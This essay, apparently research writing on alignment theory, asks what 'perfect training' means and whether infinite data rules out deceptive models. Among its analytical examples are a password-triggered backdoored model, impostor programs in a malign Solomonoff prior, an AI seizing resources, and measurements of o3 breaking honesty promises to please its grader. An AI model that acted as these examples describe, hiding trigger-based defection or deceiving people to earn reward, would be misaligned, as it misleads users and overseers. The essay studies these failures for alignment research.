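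Hubinger's footnote defines perfect training separately for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A perfectly trained model follows the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences. Formally, that environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The inputs the model received are not enough to judge it. For example, a car that leaves the road at the first bend sees mostly grass from then on, and it may steer across the grass as well as possible. We can count the first turn as a mistake only if we know what would have happened had the car stayed on the road. Hubinger's reading therefore relies here on a kind of counterfactual that it avoids for supervised learning. Its requirement is still weaker than Ngo's, because a policy can be optimal from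 its starting point regardless of what it would do in states it never reaches.

Ngo asked which environment this meant, given that the world changes. Hubinger replied that it included deployment and that one could treat a changing world as a single process with more abstract states. But the reward may have no clear value in some parts of the world, and Hubinger accepted that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down there.

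### Where "could" stops

No fact about a model determines which inputs it "could" be given. There are about 10<sup>236</sup> possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and nearly all of them are static. Under the domain standard, a model that reads handwritten digits must give the best answer to every one of these images, though most have no right answer. Excluding the static requires deciding which images count as static. Bagnell notes that control engineers often want a controller that works on all possible inputs, while statisticians regard this as impossible in problems with many dimensions and settle for good average performance.

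A second objection is that no method of learning can do well under every distribution. The relevant result is the no-free-lunch theorem, and the version in NTUA's *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides from Athens, runs as follows. Let *A* be any learning algorithm for sorting the inputs in a domain *X* into two classes, with 0-1 loss, and let the sample size *m* be any number smaller than |*X*|/2. Then there is a distribution *D* over inputs and labels such that:

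- some function *f* has a population loss of zero on *D*;
- with probability at least 1/7 over the random sample of *m* examples, the model that *A* produces has a population loss of at least 1/8.

To see why, take 2*m* equally frequent inputs and label each by a coin toss. A sample of *m* examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen, and on those the algorithm is wrong half the time on average, whatever it does. Its expected error, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so it is at least 1/4 for some labelling. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia complete the proof by showing that, for that labelling, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, since otherwise its average would be less than 1/4. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the theorem for a computer proof checker.

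Optimal worst-case loss is even harder to guarantee. If the sample omits even one input, a labelling can agree with the whole sample and still differ from the model's prediction on that input, which gives the model a worst-case error of one.

For every distribution in the theorem's proof, a perfect function exists, so "optimal on every possible input" remains a meaningful description. The theorem rules out a training method that would find such a function from a limited sample whatever the world was like. In an older version by David Wolpert, every learner is right on exactly half of the unseen inputs, averaged over all possible labellings. This average gives every labelling equal weight, an assumption that *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) calls unmotivated. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share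 a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

Richens and Everitt's family of shifts is very large, but it excludes the arbitrary relabellings used in the no-free-lunch proof. Each shift alters some parts of the same causal system and leaves the rest alone, and the agent knows which parts have changed. Because of these restrictions, a single causal model is enough to work out a good policy for every shift.

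## Optimal on average over a distribution

In statistical learning theory, a perfectly trained model is the one with the lowest population loss. This is the Bayes-optimal predictor or, if the training method can produce only certain functions, the best of those functions. This definition weights each error by how often its input occurs. In the five-input example, being wrong on A adds 0.60 to the population error, while being wrong on D adds only 0.01. Hubinger and Ngo disagree about which inputs count, but both consider a model imperfect if it makes even one mistake on an input that counts.

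The theory uses an average because many inputs have no single right answer, so one mistake is no reason to reject a classifier. *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) gives an example of where the variation comes from. A student passes a course exactly when three numbers add up to less than 7: hours of television, beers per day, and a score for laziness and other handicaps. The numbers are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. A classifier given all three can always be right. Without the third, the best classifier errs 2.0% of the time. With only the television hours, it errs 2.2% of the time, and with no information, it predicts a pass for everyone and errs 3.0% of the time. The three numbers fully determine the result, so all of these errors come from missing information.

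### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth used the averaging reading in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, the 2020 post under which Hubinger first explained "infinite data". Wentworth defined the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected reward over the training distribution. If training produces a model that does harm in use, either that model has the highest expected reward available, in which case the objective rewards a harmful model, or another model had a higher expected reward and training failed to find it. So if the objective is sound and the optimisation is perfect, the model will be safe.

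For Wentworth, the objective includes the environment in which the model is rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproducing in a world without birth control pills. A willingness to use them didn't reduce the number of children people had in that world, but it does in the modern one. Wentworth concludes that reproduction in the ancestral environment was the wrong objective for the modern one. The same is true of a virus that evolved to spread among the rodents of one Pacific island and does badly on the mainland, even though a virus has no goals that could be misaligned.

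One commenter objected that no training environment matches the real world exactly, so this definition would blame the objective for nearly every failure in deployment. Wentworth replied that the two need not match if the training method can handle the shifts people care about, and he pointed to methods that learn causal structure. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives this some support, since an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for every shift in the family they consider.

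### One scan with two best answers

Wentworth's main example was a system that learns to predict cancer from MRI scans. Scans contain so much detail that the same image will probably never occur twice in a real data set, so a model can be right about every scan in it. In infinite data, images would repeat, and some copies of an image would come from patients with cancer and others from patients without it, because a scan does not contain enough information to determine the diagnosis.

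For example, among patients with one such image, 30% might have cancer in the training data and 60% in the hospital that uses the model, perhaps because doctors there scan only people who already have symptoms.

| Answer to this image | Error rate in training | Error rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| "No cancer" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "Cancer" | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The best yes-or-no answer is "no cancer" in training and "cancer" in use. Infinite training data does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 30% rate in training. Predicting a probability does not avoid the problem. Under log loss, the best prediction in training is a 0.3 chance of cancer, which loses 0.87 nats on average in use. The best prediction in use is 0.6, which loses 0.67 nats.

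The student example shows how this can happen even if the rule that produces the labels stays the same. A student whose television hours and beers add up to 6 passes if the hidden score is below 1, which has a probability of 63%. If the average hidden score rises from 1 to 2, the probability falls to 39% and the best guess changes from pass to fail, even though the classifier's inputs for this student are the same.

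### All the data, but in what proportions?

Hubinger replied that the expectation should cover all the data, from use as well as training. This settles what Hubinger meant, and it answers the complaint that we can't infer anything about use from infinite training data.

Wentworth answered that the two sources still have to be mixed in some proportion, which could be 25% training data or 98%, and that the optimal strategy depends on that proportion. The scan is an example, assuming the image is equally common in both sources. With 25% training data, 52.5% of the patients with this image have cancer, so the best answer is "cancer". With 98% training data, 30.6% do, so the best answer is "no cancer". The best answer becomes "cancer" once more than two thirds of the data comes from use.

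Even an infinite amount of data from use may not change the best answer. Suppose that only √*n* of *n* examples come from use. A million examples then include a thousand from use, which raises the cancer rate for the image from 30% to 30.03%. As *n* grows, the number of examples from use grows without limit, but their share approaches zero, so "no cancer" remains the best answer. This supports Wentworth, at least for tasks where the best answer differs between the two sources.

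Hubinger answered that the proportions do not matter in supervised learning, because a model with perfect loss is right on every data point. That holds for noise-free tasks such as arithmetic, if some available model gets every input right.

For the scan, however, no model can be right on every data point, because the data points contradict each other. "Optimal" then means the best compromise, which depends on how many of the patients have cancer and how many don't. Say the image appears 100 times in training. If the owners retire the model after it has seen the image 100 more times in use, 90 of the 200 patients had cancer and the optimal answer was "no cancer". If they wait until it has seen the image 300 times in use, 210 of the 400 patients had cancer and the optimal answer was "cancer". So when labels are noisy, Hubinger's definition does depend on the frequencies.

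Wentworth thought the problem extended beyond exact repeats. Real learners treat many different images as equivalent, and a model that cannot distinguish two images must give them the same answer. Wentworth thought that assuming both a single correct output for each input and a model able to represent the correct function assumed away everything that makes generalisation difficult in practice. Hubinger agreed that the definition removed generalisation issues and said this was its purpose. Wentworth replied that a useful definition should separate those issues from others in the situations where they arise.

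Wentworth's argument is stronger on noisy tasks, including text prediction, where the irreducible loss is well above zero. Wentworth also suggested a fairly simple fix, which is to judge the optimal models by the deployment distribution alone. The best answer to the scan is then "cancer", whatever the training data contained. Hubinger had already proposed much the same for reinforcement learning. However, this fix requires someone to specify the deployment distribution, which is hard to do before deployment.

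Wentworth later updated the post to say that Hubinger's definitions seemed reasonable but had misleading names. In those terms, the post's argument is that a sound objective, full optimisation and no generalisation error are together enough for alignment.

Marking each input with its source, 0 for training and 1 for use, would also remove the conflict. A model could then answer "no cancer" to the image marked 0 and "cancer" to the same image marked 1, and be optimal in both places. But the training data would contain no inputs marked 1, so it would provide no reason to prefer this model to any other that is right on the inputs marked 0. A commenter on Wentworth's post said that adding the marks would amount to replacing the instruction "Be aligned" with "Be aligned during training".

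### What the exact optimum settles

A formula from Devroye and colleagues shows which answers are fixed at the optimum. For a yes-or-no task, let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of input *x*, let η(*x*) be the probability that its label is "yes", and let *g*\* be the Bayes-optimal classifier. If the inputs can be listed, the amount by which the population error of a classifier *g* exceeds the lowest possible is

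$$\text{excess error}(g) = \sum_{x:\; g(x)\neq g^*(x)} p(x)\,\big|2\eta(x)-1\big|$$

The sum covers the inputs on which *g* and *g*\* disagree. Each term is the input's frequency times the gap between the two answers' error rates. For the scan in training, η is 0.3 and the gap is 0.4, the difference between 0.70 and 0.30 in the table.

None of the terms can be negative, so the excess error is zero only if every term is zero. An optimal classifier must therefore give the better answer to every input with positive probability, however small, unless both answers are equally good. If exactly half the patients with some image have cancer, for example, the gap is zero and either answer is optimal. Log loss has no such exception, because the Kullback–Leibler term is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

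Outside the support, *p*(*x*) is zero, so a classifier can give any answer without affecting the sum. The optimum therefore doesn't determine the answer to E or, if it refers to training, the answers to scans marked 1. Worst-case loss over the whole domain would count these inputs. A commenter in the Wentworth thread gave the example of a reinforcement learning grid world with no lava in training. During training, a reward function that awards 100 points for lava gives the same results as a sensible one, so both that reward function and a policy that walks into lava whenever it can would pass as aligned.

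If inputs vary continuously, as exact heights do, each input can have probability zero. A classifier could then be wrong on any list of such heights and still be optimal.

### Rare inputs near the optimum

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, which leaves the loss on rare inputs much less constrained. Suppose a model's population loss is within ε of the lowest possible. Excess loss on the other inputs can't be negative, so the average excess on an input type with frequency *p* can be as high as ε/*p*. If that type has frequency *q* in use, it can raise the average loss in use by as much as ε*q*/*p*.

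Suppose a model has a 10-nat error on a type of input that makes up one in a million of the training distribution. This error is severe, because if the correct output is certain, the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Yet the error adds only 0.00001 nats to the population loss. If the same type of input makes up 1% of what the model receives in use, the error adds 0.1 nats to the average loss in use, ten thousand times as much.

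A difference of 0.00001 nats is too small to detect by comparing a language model's loss with the lowest possible loss, because estimates of that minimum by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues span 0.07 nats per byte, a range 7,000 times as large. A random test set of 100,000 examples has only about a 10% chance of including an input of this type. But if 1% of inputs in use are of this type, there is an even chance that one will appear among the first 69.

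There is some evidence that language models' predictions stabilize first on common inputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained copies of the same models with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copies' predictions. The predictions converged, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, though the smaller models never completed this last step. The copies came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. We would expect this if rare inputs have little influence on the average loss, although copies that agree may still be wrong.

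### Can a deceptive model be optimal?

Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model cannot be optimal under infinite data, because it has to defect on some data point, needs four premises:

1. There is some input on which the model defects.
2. This input has a positive probability under the distribution that defines the optimum.
3. Defecting gives the model a higher expected loss on this input than the best answer would.
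4. Some available model gives the best answer to every input of positive probability.

If all four premises are true, the deceptive model has a higher population loss than the model in premise 4, so it is not optimal. The argument is valid no matter how rarely the model defects.

Wentworth used a different distribution and so reached the opposite conclusion, that under perfect optimisation deception is always the fault of the objective. A model that cooperates during training and defects only in use, on inputs that training never produces, can have the highest possible expected reward on the training distribution, so premise 2 is false for that distribution. Premise 2 may be true if the distribution includes data from use. Hubinger and Wentworth could therefore agree about everything a particular model does and still disagree about whether it is optimal.

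Premise 3 fails if the harm is a side effect that the loss doesn't measure, or if the harmful output has the same loss as the best one. Premise 4 fails if no available model can get every input right. The model with the lowest average loss will then be wrong somewhere, probably on rare inputs, and the theory doesn't guarantee that those mistakes are harmless.

Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion is about the exact optimum and does not carry over to models that merely approach it. Imagine a series of models, each with a secret password of random letters. The first has a one-letter password, the second a two-letter password, and so on. Each model gives the best answer to every input unless the input begins with its password, in which case it does something harmful at a cost of 10 nats. If the opening letters of inputs are random, the *n*th model's excess loss is

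$$10 \times 26^{-n}$$

This tends to zero, so the series gets arbitrarily close to the optimum, even though every model in it is deceptive. The tenth model's password comes up by chance about once in 141 trillion inputs, but anyone who knows it can type it at any time.

Wentworth made the general point, in reply to Hubinger, that the input on which a model defects can be rare in training and common in use, so the model earns a high reward in training and behaves badly afterwards. A deceptive model may be able to tell when defecting would be worthwhile, which would make this difference in frequency likely. Hubinger's claim is therefore sound as a statement about which models count as optimal, but it gives no reason to expect that more data will remove deception at any particular point before the optimum.

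### Universal consistency without a universal rate

A learning method is consistent for a distribution if its expected population error converges to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor as the training sample grows, and universally consistent if this holds for every distribution. Nobody knew whether a universally consistent method existed until Stone's *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977) gave general conditions for consistency and showed that some nearest-neighbour methods meet them.

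One of these methods classifies a new input by a majority vote of the *k* closest training examples. As the sample size *n* increases, *k* must grow without limit while *k*/*n* shrinks to zero, for example with *k* at about √*n*. Using more examples averages out the noise in the labels, and using a shrinking share of the sample keeps those examples close to the new input. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example, where 90% of labels are +1 everywhere, the lowest possible error is 10%. Copying the single nearest neighbour gives an error of 18%, a vote of three gives 12.2%, and a vote of eleven gives 10.02%. According to Devroye and colleagues, neural networks with one hidden layer are also universally consistent if their parameters are well chosen.

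Consistency concerns average error, so a method can be consistent while remaining wrong about infinitely many possible inputs. In an example from the same textbook, half the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, which are almost certain to be irrational. The other half are drawn from all the fractions in that range, each with a positive probability. The task is to tell the fractions from the other numbers. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example cannot check whether a number is a fraction, but its expected error still tends to zero.

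After any finite sample, however, the numbers closest to an irrational training example form an interval containing infinitely many fractions, all of which the classifier gets wrong. Their combined probability shrinks as the sample grows, but an exactly optimal classifier would get every fraction right.

Universal consistency also gives no indication of how much data is enough. The coin-toss argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem applies to consistent methods too. For some labelling of *K* equally frequent inputs, any method's expected error after *n* examples is at least half the chance that a new input is missing from the sample:

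$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n$$

With 100 million examples and 10 billion possible inputs, the bound is 0.495. It does not contradict universal consistency, because for a fixed *K* it falls to zero as *n* grows. The difficult distribution differs for each sample size.

A stronger theorem in the textbook uses one distribution for all sample sizes. For any sequence of positive numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and decreases to zero, however slowly, and for any learning method, there is a distribution with a Bayes error of zero on which the method's expected error at every sample size is at least the corresponding term of the sequence. For example, the expected error could still be at least 1/160 after a billion examples and at least 1/320 after ten billion times as many. The proof again chooses the labels by coin toss, and it spreads the probability over an infinite list of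 ever rarer inputs so that the missing mass shrinks as slowly as required.

Guaranteeing a rate requires an assumption about how the labels depend on the inputs, such as that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. Restricting only the distribution of the inputs is not enough, since the theorem still holds when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Devroye and colleagues point out that data cannot confirm assumptions of this kind. No method can reliably estimate the Bayes error for all distributions, either. An experimenter with a large test set can therefore measure a model's population loss accurately and still not know how far it is from the optimum.

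### Equal loss and different behaviour

Two models can have the same population loss and behave differently on inputs that are rare or outside the support. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that are indistinguishable on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues argued that a model's credibility should be judged by stress tests rather than held-out accuracy.

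*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment on 278 models whose pretraining differed only in the random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. The models reached similar pretraining losses. The study then fine-tuned them, training them further on a narrower task. Most learned this task, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on inputs from the fine-tuning distribution. Some models generalised to inputs outside that distribution and others never did. Neither the pretraining loss nor the accuracy within the distribution distinguished the models that generalised from those that did not.

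The difference came mainly from pretraining. To find out which part of pretraining was responsible, the study combined the initial parameters of each of ten runs with the data orders of the others. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial parameters would do with another data order, or its data order with other initial parameters, so repeating a good run would require both its initial parameters and its data order.

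An earlier study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), also found that initial parameters and data order left accuracy within the training distribution unchanged but affected accuracy outside it. The difference was often 10 percentage points or more, and over 90 in the most extreme case.

None of these models had reached the exact optimum, and the pretraining losses in the 2026 study were similar but not identical, so better training might remove some of the disagreement. This could happen on inputs that are rare in training, because the optimum determines the answers to those. On inputs outside the support of the training distribution, two models could both reach the lowest possible loss and still disagree.

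## Judging what training produces instead of the optimum

If models with nearly the same loss can behave differently, knowing that a model is close to the optimum does not tell us what it will do on unusual inputs. Some researchers conclude that people should reason about the model training actually produces, not a perfect one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and Alex Turner have each argued for a version of this view, starting from the fact that many functions fit the same training data and the learning process determines which one results.

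### A condition that people can check

Shah disliked definitions based on optimal performance because it is unclear what that means. In a comment on Finnveden's post about prediction, Shah said that choosing the distribution was especially hard.

In the thread under *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Shah suggested dividing the problem differently. To be useful, the model should behave well on the training distribution, and to be safe, it should do nothing catastrophic on the deployment distribution. Shah read Hubinger's "infinite data" as a demand about all possible distributions, since the policy that walks into lava would pass if the limit covered only the training distribution. Anyone defending an objective would then have to discuss every situation that could come up. Shah preferred to put that demand in the safety condition, so that the condition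 on training would concern only behaviour and be easier to check.

A developer can estimate how often a trained model misbehaves on the training distribution by testing it on a random sample of inputs, which nobody can do for every function with optimal loss. But a good result in training gives no assurance about an input like E in the five-input example. Shah accepted that nearly all the difficulty is therefore in meeting the safety condition. In a closely related version of the proposal, only good behaviour in deployment matters in itself, and a good training objective is one way to get it.

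### Loss as a chisel

Turner's 2022 essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, compares a loss function to a chisel. A loss function does not have to describe the behaviour people want from the finished model, just as a chisel does not have to look like the statue. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The optimum of that reward is a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible, which the trainer does not want. This doesn't matter, because the trainer will change the reward long before the dog reaches that optimum.

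Each training step uses the gradient of the loss to adjust a neural network's parameters and reduce the loss on the current examples. The same parameters also determine the network's answers to other inputs, so every step changes how it generalises.

For example, suppose a model with two parameters outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with a correct output of 10. Any values of *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 10 give a loss of zero. If both start at zero, gradient descent on the squared loss raises them equally and stops at (5, 5).

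Now suppose a programmer stores *u* = *w*₁/3 in place of *w*₁, so that the model computes 3*ux*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It can still represent the same functions, but each training step now changes *w*₁ nine times as much as *w*₂, and training stops with *w*₁ at 9 and *w*₂ at 1. Given the new input (1, 0), the original model outputs 5 and the rewritten one outputs 9. Both models are optimal on the training data, and their outputs differ only because the program stores *w*₁ differently.

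According to Turner, Shah compares the usual picture, in which training optimises a network for low loss, to Newtonian mechanics, and the step-by-step picture to quantum mechanics. The step-by-step picture is more accurate but harder to reason about. Shah doesn't object to the simpler picture as long as people remember where it fails. Turner also quotes Ngo, who had wanted perfect training to cover every input a model could encounter. In the quoted passage, Ngo writes that an objective matters because samples from it shape an agent's motivations, so people should worry less about its extreme optima.

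Turner's main evidence comes from humans. The brain has circuits that reinforce behaviour, but people do not spend their lives trying to activate them. Turner gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends. To illustrate what the optimum might look like, Turner cites a 1986 medical report about a woman with an electrode in her brain for pain relief. The current also gave her pleasure, and she spent whole days stimulating herself while neglecting her family and her health.

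If Turner is right, the values people admire came from a learning process whose optimum nobody would want. That would be good evidence that an objective with a bad optimum can still produce something good, but weaker evidence about artificial networks, which learn differently. Turner thinks the central problem is predicting how a given stream of feedback will shape a model's motives, but the essay gives no method for this. The optimum is easier to work out than those motives because it depends only on the loss, the distribution and the available functions.

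### Solomonoff induction

In Solomonoff induction, the limit of infinite data is reassuring but can mislead. This is the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's idealised method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every computer program that could assign probabilities to the sequence. A program of *K* bits starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so shorter programs start with more weight. As symbols arrive, each program gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted them, and the method predicts the next symbol using the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

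Suppose that the true process generating the sequence has a program of *K* bits. Let μ<sub>*t*</sub> be the true probabilities of the symbol at step *t*, given the earlier symbols, and let *M*<sub>*t*</sub> be the method's probabilities. Under log loss, the expected excess loss at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and its total has a limit:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, M_t)\big] \le K \ln 2$$

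The weighted average includes the true program with a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so the method gives any sequence at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup> times its true probability. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of probability, so the method's total loss on the sequence exceeds the true program's by at most *K* ln 2 nats, however long the sequence is.

For a true program of 1,000 bits, the total expected excess loss is at most 693 nats over an infinite future, so the expected excess loss per prediction must tend to zero. This holds whatever programming language the method uses, although the language affects *K*.

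The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose there are only two candidate programs. The true one always predicts the next symbol with certainty, and a 900-bit impostor makes the same predictions until the billionth symbol, which it gets wrong. Both programs fit the data equally well until then, so the impostor keeps its initial advantage of 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. At the billionth symbol, the method gives the correct answer a probability of about 2<sup>−100</sup> and loses 69 nats. This rules out the impostor, and all later predictions are perfect. The total loss is well within the bound, but nothing in the earlier predictions indicated that the mistake was coming.

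The argument that the universal prior (the initial set of weights) is malign describes a motive for such an impostor. Some short programs might simulate whole universes containing intelligent beings. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using Solomonoff induction to make decisions. They could then arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions until the user relied on it, and then a false one that gave the beings influence over the user's world. Hubinger had this danger in mind when judging the proposals that relied on prediction.

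Shah agreed with Finnveden that this is not a fault in the objective, but gave a simpler reason. Solomonoff induction is a learning process, whereas outer alignment is defined by the loss at the optimum. With infinite data, Solomonoff induction is not malign in this sense. The worry is that the beings take over after a finite amount of data, which would make the infinite limit irrelevant. In the example, the predictor recovers from its mistake at once, but its user may not recover from the consequences.

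Finnveden made a similar point about whether an AI could tell that it was in a simulation. Even with infinite data, an AI could not distinguish the real world from an exact copy, but it could detect a simulation whose makers intervened, because the interventions would appear somewhere in the data. Finnveden acknowledged that real systems could not rely on this, since nobody can guarantee them data from the right distribution.

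Another commenter thought this made the defence of prediction almost empty. If "optimal" means accurate about everything that will happen, an optimal predictor is safe from impostors by definition, and the hard part is still predicting the future well enough.

### What a bad optimum can establish

Hubinger intended the definition to remove generalisation from consideration. If an objective is bad even when the learner has seen everything, more data will not fix it. Shah disliked the definition but also used the optimum in this way. Shah argued that an AI that literally did the best possible science would take over the world to get more computers, robots and laboratories. More scientific data would not remove that incentive. Finnveden replied that some ways of training a science AI, such as those that resemble training an image classifier, do not create the incentive.

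If no optimal model is aligned, training that reaches the optimum is bound to produce a misaligned model. If only some are aligned, the result depends on the learning process, which Shah and Turner want to study. The commenter who proposed the maze example in the Wentworth thread thought it practically impossible to find an objective for which every optimal model is aligned, but feasible to find one for which some are.

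Even an objective with only bad optima might produce a safe model if training stops well short of them. A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that an objective is good enough if things go well when the actual AI pursues it as well as it can, even if the objective would not withstand arbitrary optimisation. Some proposals use the AI to help people check its work, so their safeguards might suit that AI and fail with another. On this view, developers would approve an objective for one model and the way people use it, and would need to reconsider it for a more capable successor.

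### Approximations, idealisations and infinite data

The philosopher of science John Norton's distinction between approximations and idealisations helps to explain when reasoning from a limit goes wrong. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system being studied, and an idealisation as a different system, often fictitious, whose properties inexactly describe the original. For example, the formula *v* = *gt* is an approximation of the early speed of a stone falling from rest through thin air. An imaginary stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation, and the formula describes its speed exactly.

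Some approximations have no matching idealisation. In one of Norton's examples, an exponential formula approximates the growth of a colony of bacteria. The formula becomes more accurate as the colony gets larger, but for an infinite colony it reduces to "infinity = infinity".

In other cases the limiting system exists but has the wrong properties. Norton takes a sphere of radius 1 and stretches it in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, a shape like a rugby ball. As its half-length *a* goes to infinity, the shape becomes an infinite cylinder of radius 1. The ratio of surface area to volume behaves as follows:

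$$\text{long ellipsoid: } \frac{\pi^2 a}{4\pi a/3} = \frac{3\pi}{4} \approx 2.36 \qquad\qquad \text{infinite cylinder: } 2$$

As the ellipsoids get longer, their ratio approaches 2.36 rather than the infinite cylinder's 2, because every ellipsoid, unlike the cylinder, tapers towards its ends. The trend among finite ellipsoids therefore gives a better estimate for a very long ellipsoid than the infinite cylinder does.

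"Infinite data" can likewise refer to a trend or to a fictitious learner. The trend is that a fixed model's training loss approaches its population loss as the sample grows, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound limits the error for any sample size. A perfectly trained model is a fictitious learner, and whether real models resemble it depends on which properties matter.

The models with ever longer passwords behave like the ellipsoids. The perfect model is a good guide to their average loss but not to whether they are deceptive, because every one of them is deceptive and the perfect model is not. Solomonoff induction has the same problem, because after any finite number of symbols there may still be an impostor that has not yet deviated.

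The dispute over mixing training data with data from use is closer to another of Norton's cases, in which a sphere grows without limit. The ratio of its surface area to its volume tends to zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere, because no point in space is infinitely far from the centre. Similarly, "infinite data from both sources" does not define a single distribution until someone specifies the proportions.

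### Which strategy reinforcement learning selects

Experiments can address Shah and Turner's question directly when two strategies score equally well in training. A language model trained by reinforcement learning might do what its developers intend, or it might do whatever it believes will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two strategies produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

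To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of a model, each on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the difference in how often they used comprehensions indicated whose preference they followed.

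The documents had to describe both preferences. In early trials where they described only one, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please the users. Højmark and colleagues also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three.

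They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

In one evaluation, the model could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

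| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

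These results support Turner's advice to study the training process, but they count somewhat against Turner's prediction that agents probably won't end up mainly pursuing their own reward. They do not refute it, since a model can be sensitive to the grader without caring mainly about reward. The measurements also cover only coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

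The results also do not establish that training chose between two equally good strategies. Where a grader makes mistakes, a model that follows the grader will score higher than one that follows the developers. Some of the increase may therefore come from flaws in the objective, which an analysis of the optimum would also detect.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread even if the reward does not target it. Their starting point is that reinforcement learning shifts probability from some of a model's possible outputs to others. From this they recover the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under selection. In its simplest form, it is

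$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here *z* measures the trait in an output, $\bar{z}$ is the average of *z*, and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the output's probability. The trait becomes more common if outputs that have it tend to gain probability.

Suppose that half of a model's solutions involve reasoning about the grader, and that these pass 60% of the time while the rest pass 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies a solution's probability by its pass rate divided by the average pass rate, the share that reasons about the grader rises from 50% to 54.5% after one round. After ten rounds at the same pass rates, it is 86%. If both kinds of solution later pass every time, the covariance between reasoning about the grader and passing is zero, so the share stops changing. Both kinds are then optimal, and the mix depends on which had the advantage earlier.

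Real networks are more complicated because an update on one task also affects others. Even so, when Soubki and colleagues trained language models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, their estimates closely matched the measured changes in the models' traits.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues study the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it in experiments on several training pipelines and models.

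The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This might happen because narrow skills get less practice when training is more varied. If 1,000 training steps are spread over 10 environments, a skill useful in only one of them gets about 100 steps of practice. With 100 environments it gets about 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000 in both cases. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Variety also favours other skills that are useful in many environments, such as arithmetic.

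The usual way to fix a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training examples where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on the new examples too, so even with unlimited data of this kind, reward-seeking and pursuing the right goal might both remain optimal.

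## What memorisation costs, and when good prediction needs it

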